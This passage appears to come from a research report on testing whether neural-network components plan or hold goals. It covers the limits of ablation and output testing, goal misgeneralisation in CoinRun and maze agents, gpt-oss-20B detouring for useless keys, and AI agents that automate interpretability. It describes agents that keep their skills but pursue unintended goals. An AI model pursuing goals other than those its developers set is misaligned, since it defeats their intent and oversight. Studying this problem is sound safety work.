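Researchers can miss a plan if their method considers only certain kinds of features. Nainani and colleagues identify planning features by the words they promote, so they would find a plan to end a line with "trick" but might miss a plan to end it with any rhyme for "brick". They also start by discarding features that aren't needed to reproduce at least 60% of the model's prediction of the next word, so they would miss any plan among those features.

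Ablation can hide a plan because other components partly compensate for the missing one. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that later components do this when researchers remove attention heads from a language model, and that the amount of compensation varies with the input. Ablation can also make a component seem necessary when it isn't. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover their song. The sudden loss probably disturbs other regions that the song depends on.

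Testing only a network's outputs can miss a plan that it makes and then overrides, as the chess network did with some of its sacrifices.

A component might also plan only on rare, hard inputs. If it plans on one input in 10,000, the chance that *n* random inputs include at least one such case is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ.

Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 inputs, and a single case among that many would barely change the average. Developers should therefore select inputs on which a simple rule gives the wrong answer, much as the chess researchers did by keeping only puzzles that a weak network failed to solve.

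### What a finite experiment can establish

Even unlimited testing of outputs may not show how a network works. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two small systems that compute differently but, for every input, have exactly the same chance of each output after a fixed delay. In the first, four units feed signals back to one another, while in the second, signals pass along a chain in one direction. Integrated information, a measure of how much a system works as a whole, is 0.28 bits for the first and zero for the second. Recording a single unit inside the system can tell them apart with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

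He and colleagues generalise this with a quantity they call *D*\*. It measures how much evidence each trial provides, on average, against the most similar mechanism for which a claim would be false. To establish the claim with a chance of error no greater than *α*, an experiment needs at least

ln(1/*α*) / *D*\*

trials on average. With *α* at 5%, the top of the fraction is about 3. If each trial provides 0.1 units of evidence, the experiment needs at least 30 trials, and if it provides 0.001, at least 3,000. If *D*\* is zero, as when researchers can see only the outputs of the two systems above, no number of trials is enough.

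The evidence needed to support a claim also depends on the claim's form. He and colleagues tested claims about how many attention heads a language model needs for a task. They could show that two heads are enough by finding one pair that works, but showing that no pair is enough meant ruling out every pair in the model, which took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions.

Showing that a component plans is easier than showing that it doesn't, because one well-tested example of a plan is enough. Nobody has a complete list of the ways a network could store a plan, so developers can rule out only the plans they know how to look for. A negative result is still useful if they say which concepts, positions and inputs they tested.

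Developers also have to repeat the tests whenever they retrain a component. In a study by He and colleagues, copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting points could need different numbers of attention heads for the same task, although all were about 99% accurate or better.

### A goal without a plan

A network can have a goal without planning, like the robot that simply turns toward its charger. It can also plan without a lasting goal of its own, like the route-finder in the divided Sokoban system, which would plan toward whichever target it was given.

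In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. In tests with the coin elsewhere, the agents usually ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

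The agent might have been running to the end of the level or to the wall beside the coin. To find out which, the researchers made the wall passable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest value to the position just before the wall. The critic and the part that chooses actions had therefore learned different targets, and neither target was the coin.

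How often the agent gets the coin doesn't reliably show its goal, because the agent often runs into the coin on its way through the level. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way collected the misplaced coin in 59% of levels, and a baseline agent did so in 56%. The small difference may exist only because the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

More varied training reduces the problem. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when they placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) spread the coins over the last 20% of each level, and the agent learned to find them anywhere. On a narrow task where the coin never moves, training can't distinguish an agent that pursues the coin from one that runs to the right.

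Nobody seems to have looked for plans in the CoinRun agents. Running right and jumping over obstacles may require only heuristics, and Langosco and colleagues say that their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimization.

### Redirecting a maze agent

Langosco and colleagues also trained networks to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the inside of one of these networks, which has 3.5 million parameters. When the cheese was somewhere else, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner. The researchers could predict which it would do with 82.4% accuracy from three distances in the maze, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would go to the cheese. The network seems to have at least two targets, and the maze's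 layout influences which one it pursues.

The researchers found 11 channels about halfway through the network that track the cheese. They could often send the agent to a different part of the maze by changing one of the 32,768 activations at that point. But the agent sometimes ignored the false target this created, especially if it was far from the path to the corner. Changing all 11 channels worked only slightly better, and moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must also track the cheese in other ways.

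These edits changed where the agent went, but they don't show how it found the way. Steering the taxi network's goal compass also changed the taxi's direction, and that compass was only a heuristic. A compass alone would lead the maze agent into dead ends, so the agent may well have worked out routes, but Mini and colleagues didn't look for them in its activations. Slight evidence suggests that it also relied partly on heuristics. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict whether the agent would go for it, even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps, which is what the choice should depend on if the agent compared routes.

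### What would show a stable goal

An agent with a stable goal should pursue the same target in many situations. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes. Most trained on one object and then on a second. The researchers then put two objects in each maze, in many combinations the agents had never seen, and recorded which one each agent reached first. They gave every object a score for each agent and modelled the chance of choosing A over B as

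1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

A one-point lead in score corresponds to a 73% chance of being chosen. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. Preferences from the first stage of training often lasted through the second. The agents' choices were therefore fairly consistent, but a network could produce the same choices without planning, by adding a few points for a cross shape and a few for the colour red.

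Changing the represented goal should also change the plan. In the Sokoban experiments, researchers altered the planned routes directly. To test the goal, they could instead make the network represent an ordinary floor square as a target, without altering the routes themselves, and check whether the planned routes for the boxes now lead there. This would show whether the plan depends on the represented goal, which neither the maze experiment nor the Sokoban experiments did.

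Tests are most informative when the suspected goal differs from the rewarded one. Researchers then have to rule out incompetence, because an agent that can't complete the rewarded task also earns nothing. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does this by also measuring how well agents achieve the suspected goal. One of its games rewards agents for opening chests, each of which takes one key. The test levels have at most three reachable chests, so an agent that carries more than three keys is probably pursuing keys even when it has no use for them.

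Keys also diverted gpt-oss-20B, which was told only to reach a goal square. When Arghal and colleagues gave it two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, it picked up the key 67% of the time. They suggest it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A goal in a prompt may therefore compete with tendencies from earlier training, which matters for systems that use general models as narrow components.

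An agent can also fail to reach its goal because it is wrong about where things are. Arghal and colleagues decoded gpt-oss-20B's internal map of each grid and found that, on average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right on the decoded map. That figure probably overstates how many of these mistakes the map explains, since a random move would sometimes be right on the map too.

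*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that an agent need not store a goal internally, because goal-directed behaviour can emerge from its interaction with its surroundings. If so, failing to find a represented goal doesn't show that a component is harmless. The CoinRun agent, for instance, might have had no representation of the end of the level, only a habit of moving right. But a habit is less likely than a plan to produce a new strategy when something blocks it, so it still matters whether the goal guides a plan.

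### Automating the tests

A large system could have too many components for people to test by hand, so developers may want AI agents to do it. Du and Chung's agents recovered most of the known findings about the Sokoban agent, but their success depended heavily on how the researchers organised them. Two other AI research systems had at least as much time for experiments, about 44 hours, but recovered only 6% to 19% of the findings. They seem to have chosen unsuitable things to probe for early on, which limited all their later work.

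In the better system, a supervisor agent discouraged the others from changing topic, and the agents regularly reviewed their own work. Without these two features, the system recovered 58% of the findings instead of 76%. The drop was largest for findings from interventions, because they build on earlier probing results. These findings also matter most for deciding whether a component plans.

Du and Chung asked their agents to look for plans only in the Sokoban network, which does plan. Their results therefore don't show how often the agents would report a plan that isn't there. Developers could measure this by giving the agents networks that are very unlikely to plan, such as one trained to predict random legal moves in Othello.
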